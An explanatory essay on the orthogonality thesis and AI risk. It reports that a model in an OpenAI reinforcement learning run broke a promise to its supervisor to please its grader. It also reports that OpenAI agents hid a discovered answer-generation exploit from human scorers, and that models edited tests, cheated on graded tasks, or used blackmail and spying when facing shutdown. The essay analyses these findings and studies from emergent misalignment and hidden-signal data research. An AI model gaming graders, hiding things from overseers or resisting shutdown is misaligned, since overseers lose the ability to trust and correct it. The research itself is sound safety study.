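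Curiosity as a final goal therefore seems most useful to beginners, since a skilled agent can do better by exploring only when it has a reason to. This gives some support to the claim that learning tends to produce curious agents, but much less to the claim that they will want nothing else. An agent can be curious and also want paperclips, and designers can stop rewarding curiosity once the agent has learned enough.

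Yudkowsky's reply defends the strong form, which compares finished agents. He doesn't claim that all goals are equally easy to instil, and according to a note on Arbital, some may be much harder to build and test in practice.

### The argument from evolution

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues more broadly that intelligence can't work at all without a rich set of values. In living things, these values are what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that reject bad options before natural selection does. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. Pain, fear, curiosity and social norms play a similar role in more complicated situations.

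To extend this from animals to machines, the paper relies on the frame problem, the difficulty of knowing which of the countless possible consequences of an action deserve attention. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In any realistic situation, there are far too many possible sequences of events for an agent to examine them all. Chess alone has about 30^60, or 4 × 10^88, possible sequences of moves.
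2. An intelligent agent must therefore ignore nearly all of them and attend to what is relevant.
3. Values determine what is relevant.
4. An agent with one rigid goal and no other values would have nothing to guide its attention, and would drown in possibilities.

The first two steps are right, and they rule out any agent that plans by exhaustive search. But chess is a counterexample to the fourth step. Chess programs have a single fixed goal, to win, and play far better than any human without examining 10^88 sequences. They estimate how promising each position is and concentrate on the best ones. Their designers can program these estimates or have the system learn them from the results of games.

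In chess, something is relevant if it affects the chance of winning. A program may rate a safe king or an extra knight highly, but only as a means to winning. The third step is therefore true if "values" includes instrumental ones, but the argument then shows only that a paperclip maximizer would need many instrumental values. It would have to notice smoke, worn bearings and angry neighbours, because these affect how many paperclips it can make.

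The paper's account of evolution fits this reading. It describes taste, pain and fear as stand-ins for fitness, the single standard that shaped them all. Engineers could in principle use another standard, such as the number of paperclips produced, to shape an equally rich set of selectors in a machine.

The paper also argues that no agent could achieve an open-ended goal like removing every obstacle to paperclip production, because it would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, tree roots, software bugs and endless other things, and all the ways its precautions might interfere with one another. But a human company that aliens paid to make paperclips would face the same list, and companies run factories without completing it. They deal with the most likely problems and respond to the rest as they arise. An agent can be extremely intelligent without being able to find the best possible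 plan. An agent that wanted to protect human welfare couldn't list every obstacle either.

The argument is more persuasive about how learned minds are likely to turn out. Just as animals came to want food for its own sake, a machine trained to make paperclips might come to want many of the things that helped it do so during training. Paperclips might be only one of the things it wants, or it might not want them at all. This would be a problem for anyone trying to train a pure paperclip maximizer, but it wouldn't make the machine's goals humane, because they would depend on what had been useful in training.

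The paper says that AI systems have no drive to survive or reproduce, because people select them for being useful, and it doesn't claim that they acquired values in the way that animals did. Its optimism rests on the claim that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge from the text they learn from. This claim is about one way of training machines, and whether it is true depends on what that training produces.

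In its conclusion, the paper warns against letting AI agents copy themselves. If the copies varied and the most prolific spread, they could evolve values that conflict with ours, and might compete with us for electricity. It adds that their intelligence would make them more dangerous than computer viruses. The paper therefore accepts that a machine could be intelligent and have values hostile to human interests if a different process shaped it.

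## Which goals does the training of current AI models produce?

Developers first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing. The resulting base model has no default personality, according to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*. It imitates whoever seems to have written the text it is given. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it nearly always plays one character, usually a friendly assistant. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and a grader scores the results. For skills such as coding, the grader is often a program that checks only the final answer. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* explains that if cheating leads to the right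 answer, training reinforces it as strongly as honest work.

None of these stages writes a final goal into the model, and its apparent goals can change with the text it receives. In February 2024, a user found a question that made Microsoft's Copilot call itself SupremacyAGI and demand worship. Researchers therefore usually measure something looser than a final goal, such as the preferences a model states or what it tends to do across many tasks. These measurements are mainly evidence about the likelihood and trainability claims, since even a very strong correlation between capability and goals, like the one among the 200 imaginary agents, would not make any pairing of the two impossible.

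### Preferences in 23 models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and then looked for a utility function that would predict the answers. Because models don't always give the same answer, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

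chance of preferring x to y = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. If x averages 1.2 and y averages 0.7, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 69 per cent of the time.

This formula fitted the more capable models better, with capability measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for circular preferences among sets of three outcomes. A model that chose at random between each pair would have circular preferences in 25 per cent of sets, since 2 of the 8 possible combinations of answers are circular. In the largest models the figure was below 1 per cent.

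The larger models also treated some outcomes as means to others. In 20 small scenarios, their ratings of an early situation increasingly matched how likely it was to lead to a good ending, and this pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had given the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

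These results support Jessica Taylor's point that agents tend to become more consistent as they become more intelligent. Consistency restricts the content of preferences very little, but Mazeika and colleagues found that the content changed too. More capable models tended to have utilities more similar to each other's, and to give lower ratings to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force.

This is evidence against independence, because the capability of these models partly predicts their preferences, but it doesn't show that capability causes those preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect the models became alike because their developers trained them on much of the same text. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need equally capable models trained on very different texts. Armstrong's convergence claim is also about every superintelligence humans could design, and 23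 similarly made models are a poor sample of those.

The method of asking also has weaknesses. A model that always answered "A" would choose x in one order and y in the other, so it would appear exactly indifferent. If weaker models tend more to favor one letter, some of the apparent growth in decisiveness is just the loss of that habit. Most of the experiments also rely on models' stated preferences, and developers train chatbots to say certain things.

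The study's most startling result needs particular care. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would exchange roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny such a preference if someone asked directly. They got this figure by fitting a curve to the model's utility for N lives in each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e^(difference in b / a). If the difference in b is 0.23, the exchange rate is about 1.3 to 1 when a is 1, but about 10 to 1 when a is 0.1. A slight leaning towards one country can therefore look like a huge difference in the value of a life if the model's preferences depend little on the number of lives. Such a model would still have odd preferences, but it wouldn't necessarily have a considered view that one life is worth ten others.

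Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about futures in which the model's own preferences had been reversed. Larger models were more averse to these futures, especially when the reversed preference was a strong one. This resembles Gandhi's attitude to the pill and is some evidence that reflective stability might appear without anyone designing it. But disliking a described future is much easier than preventing it, and Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that the models resist changes to their values.

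### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can change far more of a model's behaviour than the examples cover. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks where the assistant's answer contained a security flaw and no warning. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on similar tasks. It also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to its developers' intentions, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

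*Emergent Misalignment* first reported this effect in 2025 and gave it that name. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for the same insecure code, for example to teach a security class, so the code alone doesn't explain it. It also did not appear in models trained on secure code or in models trained to stop refusing harmful requests.

Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intention is what matters. Suppose, for example, that the model starts with a 1 in 1,000 probability that the assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant puts flaws in its code 90 per cent of the time, and a decent one does so by mistake 5 per cent of the time. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 0.9 / 0.05 = 18. After three such answers, the odds are 18³ / 999, or nearly 6 to 1 in favour of malice. If the user had asked for flawed code, both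 assistants would supply it, and the odds would not change. Fine-tuning may have a similar effect on a model that has learned to imitate many kinds of people, though it doesn't literally perform this calculation.

An experiment described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* also supports this explanation. Researchers trained a model to use nineteenth-century names for birds, and the model began to express nineteenth-century opinions about women too.

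It may also be easier for training to produce a generally bad character than one with a single bad habit. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task, looking for a model that learned the task just as well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example, though other schedules or methods might still produce one. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning also helped to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards, so the outcome depends partly on what the model had already learned.

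Capability seems to matter as well. Betley and colleagues report that the effect was nearly absent in weaker recent models, occurred in about 20 per cent of GPT-4o's answers, and reached about 50 per cent with the newer GPT-4.1. If similar training makes more capable models worse, then goals and capability are not independent in this process. But these models differ in many ways besides capability. Another team trained models on other data, such as bad medical advice and risky financial advice, and produced misalignment rates of up to 40 per cent. Some of its models were very small, with only half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

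Betley and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal. The fine-tuned GPT-4o made threats and gave dangerous advice, but it did not work steadily towards anything in the way a paperclip maximizer would. The experiments are therefore better evidence about trainability than about which final goals capable systems will have. Someone who wanted the model to write insecure code and change in no other way would have failed, because the fine-tuning also changed its behaviour well outside coding.

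Stopping the training early would not have been enough to prevent misalignment, and neither would starting from a base model, one not yet trained to act as an assistant. Betley and colleagues tested copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model from Alibaba, after every 10 steps of training. The copies trained on insecure code and those trained on secure code began to differ in their alignment after about 40 steps, while their performance on the coding task was still improving. Stopping before they diverged would therefore have meant stopping before they had finished learning the task. A base model fine-tuned on insecure code also gave misaligned answers when the researchers put their questions inside a coding task.

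Checking the training data for anything sinister may not be enough either. Betley and colleagues produced misalignment by training models on lists of numbers written by a model told to be evil, but many of those lists contained numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports a stricter test. Researchers had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 write number sequences, then removed every sequence that contained one of 34 suspicious numbers. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

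### Pleasing the grader

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to do a task well, or to do whatever the grader will score highly. These two goals produce the same behaviour when the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish them by changing what a model believes about its grader. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that these beliefs change its behaviour.

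Their method has three steps:

1. Write thousands of fictional memos, articles and training manuals in which the grader prefers one thing and someone else prefers the opposite. For example, the grader likes single quotation marks in code and users like double ones.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on a set with the preferences reversed.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and measure how far their behaviour differs in the grader's favour.

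Telling the model what the grader likes would be less reliable, because the model might recognise a test. Changing only its beliefs about the grader would leave the result ambiguous, because a helpful model might conclude that users like single quotation marks too. The researchers therefore make the model believe that the grader and users have opposite preferences, so that a wish to help users can't explain why it follows the grader's.

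To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, then used it to try to identify whom each model had been trained to please. This mostly worked, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They think this model had learned its role poorly.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capability and included no safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of the others, such as users and leadership, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to anything it had read.

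The most important test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The early checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise roughly doubled when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while the late checkpoint's odds rose by a factor of about 68. Someone who saw the late checkpoint only when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty would have considered it the more honest of the two.

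The pattern appeared again in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open models, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

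Capability and reward-seeking rose together in the o3 run, which counts against their independence in that run. But more reinforcement learning could have caused both, and a model that became equally capable by another route might not seek reward. The evidence of a rise during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks. There are signs of similar behaviour in another model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, when neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one.

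A less controlled example comes from June 2026, when OpenAI's agents were being evaluated on their cybersecurity skills. According to the Hindustan Times, about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and within a day they had worked out how the system generated the answers to their tasks. They then spent days on a way to hide what they had learned, in case a human scorer disqualified them. Agents that care about their scores would be expected to act this way, but nobody ran the comparison that would rule out other motives.

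Even a perfect measurement of reward-seeking wouldn't reveal a model's final goal. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or only to stop developers from changing some other goal. Both kinds of model would behave the same way while someone was grading them.

A model that wants approval for its own sake resembles Bostrom's AI that follows the letter in an envelope. The model's goal is still to do whatever the grader rewards, but its behaviour changes as it learns about the grader. If developers penalise such a model for lying, it may learn only that this grader dislikes lies. Højmark and colleagues worry that alignment training could therefore look successful without changing the model's goal.

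Reward-seeking can also depend on the setting. Astral Codex Ten describes an August 2026 experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated freely on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary model elsewhere. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, for example, and would do such things only when a prompt told it that it would be graded and it could see a grader in its surroundings. GPT-4o's bad behaviour spread well beyond code, while Hacker Opus behaved badly only in situations that looked like tests. It is hard to say which behaviour reflects Hacker Opus's final goal, or whether it has one.

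### How a trait spreads

Researchers have begun to borrow mathematics from evolutionary biology to predict which traits will spread during reinforcement learning. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which relates the change in a trait to how closely it goes together with success. In its simplest form:

change in the trait's average level = covariance of the trait with reward / average reward

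Suppose a model writes 100 answers, and 20 of them contain an apology. Fifteen of those 20 are correct, as are 40 of the other 80. If training kept only the 55 correct answers, the share containing an apology would rise from 20 to about 27 per cent. The equation gives the same increase, since the covariance is 0.15 − 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.04, and 0.04 / 0.55 is about 0.07. Apologies would become more common because they happened to accompany correct answers, even though apologising didn't make any answer correct.

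The paper's simulation uses a learner that is a table of action probabilities, and only an action's quality affects its reward. The trait still spread when it was correlated with quality, and the Price equation tracked the changes very closely. But the trait could not spread if no action had it at the start.

Reinforcement learning by itself therefore cannot reinforce paperclip-seeking in a model that never does anything for the sake of paperclips. Developers could get round this by first fine-tuning the model on examples of paperclip-seeking. A real network might also acquire the trait indirectly, because training one behaviour changes others, as training on insecure code did.

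Traits that are present but rare spread slowly at first. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an equation for this. Let π be the share of attempts that show a behaviour, and L its log-odds, ln(π / (1 − π)). Let g be how much better the behaviour scores than the alternatives, in standard deviations, and κη a constant that depends on the training method. Then:

dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π × (1 − π)

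If g stays the same throughout, solving the equation shows how long a behaviour takes to reach half of all attempts:

| Share at the start | Time to reach 50%, compared with starting at 10% |
|---|---:|
| 10% | 1 |
| 1% | 8 times as long |
| 0.1% | 76 times as long |

A fairly common behaviour with a small advantage under the reward can therefore become dominant while a rare one with a larger advantage is still rare. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this sort of pattern "rich-get-richer". The Beam researchers found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helped predict its behaviour afterwards, but that how often a behaviour occurred could change dramatically. Combining a behaviour's starting share with its advantage gave better predictions.

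For the likelihood claim, this means the goals of trained models should depend on the text and examples they began with as well as on what the grader rewards. Two developers could use the same grader and get models with different goals. None of the equations contains a term for how good or sensible a goal is.

Reward-seeking may have an advantage that grows with the variety of tasks, because working out what the grader wants helps on nearly every task, while a trick for passing one kind of test helps only on that kind. For example, a specialised trick might start out 1,000 times as strong as this general strategy, with each round of successful practice strengthening either of them by 10 per cent. After 100 rounds on one kind of task, both have grown equally, so the trick is still 1,000 times as strong. If the 100 rounds are instead spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each with its own trick,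 each trick gets 10 rounds and grows by a factor of 2.6. The general strategy gets all 100 rounds and grows by a factor of about 13,800, which makes it about five times as strong as any trick.

My numbers would be less dramatic if a rare strategy got less practice, as the Beam equation implies.

*Physics of RL* develops this idea with a mathematical model in which reward-seeking can win however unlikely it is at the start, provided the training is varied enough. For each tenfold drop in the starting probability, the variety must be multiplied by about the same factor for reward-seeking to win. The essay presents the model's connection with real training as a hypothesis. The o3 results fit this hypothesis, but Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later points in one run, not more and less varied training.

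A proper test would change only the variety of training, not the amount, and would separate the reasons a trait becomes more common. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) proposes a framework for separating these reasons, called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes the separate training pressures on a trait as measurable quantities so that researchers can find the cause of an unwanted trait and try to remove it.

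### Can developers choose a model's values?

If a few examples of bad behaviour can make a model worse in general, a few good ones might make it better. OpenAI researchers tested this by adding a small share of conversations to a model's ordinary reinforcement learning in which it was rewarded for honesty, fairness and concern for people's well-being. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer*, the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including ones on deception, flattery and health advice. Training on health conversations alone also reduced cheating on unrelated tasks. Later fine-tuning intended to make the model harmful was less effective than usual.

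This supports a modest version of the trainability claim, that developers can push a capable model towards some chosen broad traits. The full claim covers any goal, including maximising paperclips, and nobody in the experiment tried to instil such an unusual goal. A reward-seeking model might also do well on many of these benchmarks by recognising what scores well.

Chloe Li and colleagues at the Anthropic Fellows Program tried to control more precisely what a model learns from its examples. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter*, they trained one model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by pro-American values, and an identical model on documents that explained the same preferences by affordability. They then fine-tuned both models on those preferences, such as liking cream cheese and disliking Brie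 de Meaux. The first model went on to favour pro-American policies, and the second came to prefer accessible products in art and fashion.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone doesn't determine a goal, and the cheese experiment shows the same problem in training. The models were trained on the same examples of behaviour, but what they learned from them depended on the text they had been trained on earlier. Developers can use this to their advantage if they know which explanation of the examples a model will adopt. Otherwise, a model could learn every example correctly and still acquire values they didn't intend.

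Li's team also tested the method on scenarios in which an AI agent discovers that someone is about to shut it down and could prevent this by blackmail or spying. Training on documents about the intended values before fine-tuning reduced the average rate of harmful behaviour from 54 to 7 per cent in one model, Qwen3-32B, and from 68 to 5 per cent in another, Qwen2.5-32B. An existing OpenAI method reduced the rates to 14 and 48 per cent. The documents worked only if they presented a behaviour as a consequence of a value, rather than just mentioning the two together.

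Mazeika and colleagues tried to change preferences more directly. They simulated an assembly of citizens with profiles drawn from American census data and trained a model to match the assembly's choices. The model's political bias decreased, including in situations the training had not covered. This is closer than the other experiments to loading a chosen utility function, but the evidence is again about the choices a model makes when asked.

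Li's team hasn't yet tested its method under reinforcement learning, and that is the stage at which o3 became more sensitive to its grader.

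## What does each version imply about AI risk?

Most arguments that AI could be dangerous begin with the weak form, the claim that agents of any intelligence could pursue any tractable goal. If the weak form is true, intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good goals, though a highly intelligent AI could still have them. This doesn't make a bad outcome likely, so arguments that one is likely also need stronger claims, including claims about what training produces.

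### What the weak form rules out

The weak form contradicts the view that a smart enough AI will automatically be good. A commenter on *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* remembers this view as surprisingly popular when the thesis appeared. People expected a clever AI to work out what was right, or what its designers had intended, and to behave well unless someone deliberately programmed it not to.

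Yudkowsky once argued along these lines. He ran an organisation that aimed to create an AGI, and wrote that a superintelligence would help us achieve almost any ultimate goal, such as joy, truth or freedom. *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* describes the plan as building an AGI that would work out the meaning of life and then achieve it. According to an author comment on the post, the argument is just as valid if we replace "the meaning of life" with "turning the world into paperclips". Yudkowsky eventually changed his mind, which the post attributes partly to the orthogonality thesis.

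Arbital draws two practical conclusions from the thesis. People could build a nice AI, but they could also fail, in which case the AI would not decide to be nice on its own. The first conclusion gets less attention. A commenter on *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* points out that someone could even use the thesis to argue for pressing ahead with AGI. If an AGI can have any goal, we "just" need to build one that wants to improve the world, and the thesis doesn't imply that this is hard.

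The thesis doesn't say that giving an AI good goals is easy. Bostrom limits his claim to logical possibility, and he warns in the same footnote that giving a superintelligence a "human-respecting" goal might be difficult in practice. Armstrong thinks the thesis is useful to AI designers mainly as a warning that intelligence won't guarantee good goals. He expects the first AIs to come from a specific team with specific methods, aiming at a narrow range of goals. The team might miss that range, or it might instil exactly the goal it chose and later realise that it wanted something else.

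The introductory article *What is the orthogonality thesis?* points out that even the strong form does not predict which systems people will try to build. Someone could therefore accept both forms and put the chance of a disastrous AI at one in a million, or at nine in ten.

### The charge of equivocation

Critics say that people who worry about AI slide from the modest claim that a hostile superintelligence is possible to bolder claims. One is that there is a substantial chance of a hostile superintelligence, and a bolder one still is that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated. The 2022 forum post that polled readers about the word "orthogonal" calls this a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone defends a modest claim when challenged and relies on a bold one the rest of the time.

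That last claim doesn't imply that disaster is nearly certain, even if only one goal in a billion is compatible with human life. A superintelligence would have a one in a billion chance of having a goal we could survive if its goal were drawn at random, but even complete independence between intelligence and goals doesn't imply a random draw. Similarly, a safe with a nine-digit code has a billion possible codes, but its owner can open it on the first attempt because she doesn't choose the digits at random.

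Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked in a forum comment why we should expect to hit such a tiny target without a specific reason. Developers are trying to hit it, which is a specific reason, but how good a reason depends on their methods. Poor methods may do better than chance and still be unreliable.

Several well-known passages at least invite the slide:

- The abstract of Armstrong's paper describes Bostrom's thesis as the idea that goals and intelligence are "independent of each other".
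- Bostrom himself mentions the "independence of intelligence and final goals" that the thesis implies.
- Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods*, cite Bostrom's paper for the statement that a superintelligence's goals are "essentially arbitrary".
- In an argument written for the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky lists orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the possibility of rapid gains in capability. He concludes that AGI "by default does things we regard as harmful".

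Bostrom's wording is the easiest to excuse, because he goes on to explain how we might predict a superintelligence's goal rather than treating it as random. If the designers are competent, the AI will pursue the goal they chose, so it helps to know who they are and what they want. If they make the AI by copying a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives. Even if nobody knows its final goal, instrumental convergence lets us predict some of its instrumental goals.

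"Essentially arbitrary" is more of a problem because it could mean that any goal is possible, as Bostrom argues, or that no goal is much more likely than another. To compare the value of AI safety research with that of storing food, we need to know how likely bad goals are, and Bostrom's paper doesn't establish this.

Yudkowsky's conclusion also goes further than orthogonality alone supports. The words "by default" make it a claim about likelihood, which depends on what developers would ordinarily do. If they paid no attention to human welfare, instrumental convergence would give some reason to expect harm. But if they ordinarily trained an AI to be helpful and the training mostly worked, the conclusion would be false. Yudkowsky does treat the difficulty of the problem as a separate matter, since he immediately goes on to "further reasons" why it might be hard to solve. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*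 also separates the two, taking orthogonality for granted and claiming that alignment is lethally difficult with current techniques.

Nora Belrose accuses Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) of treating a possibility as a probability. Bostrom writes that an AI that only calculates digits of pi would be "technically a lot easier" to build than a benevolent one, and infers that the first superintelligence may have some such goal "absent a special effort". The claim about ease is an extra premise, so he isn't inferring likelihood from possibility alone. But the premise is doubtful for systems like today's language models, whose apparent goals depend heavily on human writing and on what graders reward. Nobody has shown that such training makes calculating pi an easier final goal to instil than being helpful.

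Belrose argues more generally that the thesis is trivial, false or unintelligible, depending on how we read it. In Belrose's view, it is trivial as a claim about possible minds and false as a claim about how often certain goals accompany high intelligence. Defenders reply that the thesis was always about what is possible and that they meant it to be obvious. An obvious claim can still be useful to someone who has overlooked it, as Yudkowsky's early plan shows.

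A commenter on *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* compares the thesis to natural selection. "What survives, survives" is trivial, but it becomes a powerful theory when we add facts about mutation. The comparison is fair, but it supports part of Belrose's complaint, because the theory's power comes mostly from the added facts. The commenter adds to the orthogonality thesis the claim that most randomly chosen goals would be bad for us, just as randomly rearranging the atoms in a patient's body might cure their cancer but would almost certainly kill them. Even with this addition, we would need to know how closely the training of real AIs resembles a random choice to judge the risk.

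### Three claims about feasible methods

On Arbital, Yudkowsky says that most of the practical implications depend on three narrower claims about the methods people could actually use to develop AI:

- Implementation dependence (some methods would produce AIs that share our values and others wouldn't) is, in his view, the core of the case that solving the alignment problem is both necessary and possible.
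- Value loadability (at least one method lets developers choose the goal) would allow anyone who could also describe a good goal to combine the two.
- Pragmatic inevitability (nearly all methods lead to agents that act on the same goal) is something that stories about the future often assume when they mention in passing what AIs will "want".

Suppose there are ten feasible ways to build a superintelligence, and three of them would produce one that shares our values. Then implementation dependence is true. Work on alignment is necessary because the other seven methods would go wrong, and it could succeed because good methods exist. But we can't infer the chance of disaster from implementation dependence alone, because that chance also depends on which methods companies use. There is no disaster if every company uses one of the three good methods, but there may well be one if the bad methods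 are much cheaper.

Value loadability would make accidents easier to avoid, but it could increase the danger from misuse. If developers could give a superintelligence any goal, anyone with the same method and enough computing power could give one the goal of destroying humanity.

### A risk argument in six premises

Here is a short version of the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, with the version of the thesis that each premise uses:

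1. People will build highly capable agents that pursue long-term goals. This is a forecast and uses no version of the thesis.
2. A highly capable agent could have a final goal that conflicts with human survival. This is the weak form, applied to harmful goals.
3. There is a substantial chance that the methods people use will give an agent such a goal. This is a likelihood claim.
4. The agent will keep the goal as it becomes more capable, or replace it with another harmful one. This is close to the dynamic claim about reflective stability, which Armstrong doesn't defend.
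5. The goal will give the agent reason to gather resources and stop people from interfering. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
6. The agent will be capable enough to succeed against people and rival AIs. This needs something like the strong form, since a harmful goal must not make the agent much less efficient, and it also needs facts about who has power.

The conclusion is that there is a substantial chance of catastrophe.

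The third premise entails the second, because an agent can't be likely unless it is possible. Someone who has shown that training is likely to produce harmful goals therefore doesn't need the weak form. Its role is to answer people who would dismiss the third premise before looking at the evidence because they think a highly intelligent agent couldn't have such goals.

Two people can accept the weak form completely and still disagree about the danger. Suppose both are certain that such agents will exist and will have reason to gather resources. They also agree that a harmful goal has an 80 per cent chance of lasting, and that an agent with a lasting harmful goal has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding. One of them thinks that training has a 2 per cent chance of producing such a goal, and the other thinks it has a 50 per cent chance:

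- 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent
- 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20 per cent

The second estimate is 25 times the first, and no argument about possible minds could tell us which is closer to the truth.

One could also dispute the first premise, because developers might build AIs that each perform a limited service instead of agents with ambitions of their own. *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* accepts that such AIs are possible and sometimes useful. But it argues that some people want to change the world and would like AIs that try to change it too, and that the existence of such people is enough to create the risk.

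A commenter there thinks the usual discussion takes the fourth premise for granted. If almost any goal is possible, so are agents whose goals drift, agents that let people correct their goals, and intelligent systems with no goals. An AI that accepts correction would give its developers more than one chance to get its goal right. Such AIs aren't likely just because they're possible either, so researchers would have to show that training can produce them and that they stay correctable as they improve.

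*What is the orthogonality thesis?* mentions a more unusual reason to doubt that harmful goals would last. Petersen argues that some AIs with complex goals might come to see their human creators as earlier versions of themselves. Agents usually try to preserve their goals over time, so these AIs might further their creators' goals too. This could happen even if the weak form is true, but only if the AI sees its creators this way, which an AI with a simple goal might not.

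*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* objects that arguments for doom usually need capable AIs to have "completely stupid goals". None of the six premises requires this. An AI that wanted only to become more intelligent could still want our land and electricity, and the essay says that it might be indifferent to our survival. If simple goals are hard to keep, as the essay argues, the risk might even be higher, because developers who gave an AI a good goal would also have to prevent that goal from changing.

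The essay takes very seriously a different danger, from AIs that fall far short of superintelligence. A crude system with access to automated laboratories, hacking tools and money could set off a chain of failures without reflecting on its goals. This danger doesn't depend on what goals extremely intelligent agents would have, so people who reject every version of the orthogonality thesis could still worry about it.

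### Would it be good news if the thesis were false?

Someone who hopes that AI will be safe might also hope that the orthogonality thesis is false. Christiano, who thought human values a likelier casualty than paperclips, warned in the comments on Arbital that most of the plausible ways for it to fail would be bad news, "perhaps very bad news". The effect depends on which goals turn out to be impossible or costly:

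| How the thesis might fail | What it would mean for people |
|---|---|
| Every highly intelligent agent adopts good goals | Mistakes in an AI's goal would correct themselves |
| Powerful agents can stably pursue only goals about their own sensory data | Nobody could build a powerful AI that went on caring about people |
| Complex goals make agents less efficient than simple ones | An AI that wanted human welfare would be at a disadvantage |
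| Competition leaves only agents that value intelligence itself | The survivors might have no concern for us |

Only the first of these would make a superintelligence safe whatever its designers did, and Christiano found it the least plausible. He told Yudkowsky that he might be more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about the problem of controlling AI, and that his optimism came from faith in humanity and the people working on AI. But he estimated that a 5 per cent loss of efficiency would reduce a well-intentioned project's chances only slightly. If only goals about sensory data were stable, the effect would be much greater, because even a project with no competitors would fail.

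Training could create a similar problem if developers can't improve an AI's abilities without also changing its goals. They might know exactly which goal they want but have no way to produce a highly capable AI that has it. But if an AI were useful only when it understood and respected people's wishes, companies would have a commercial reason to solve part of the problem before selling the AI.
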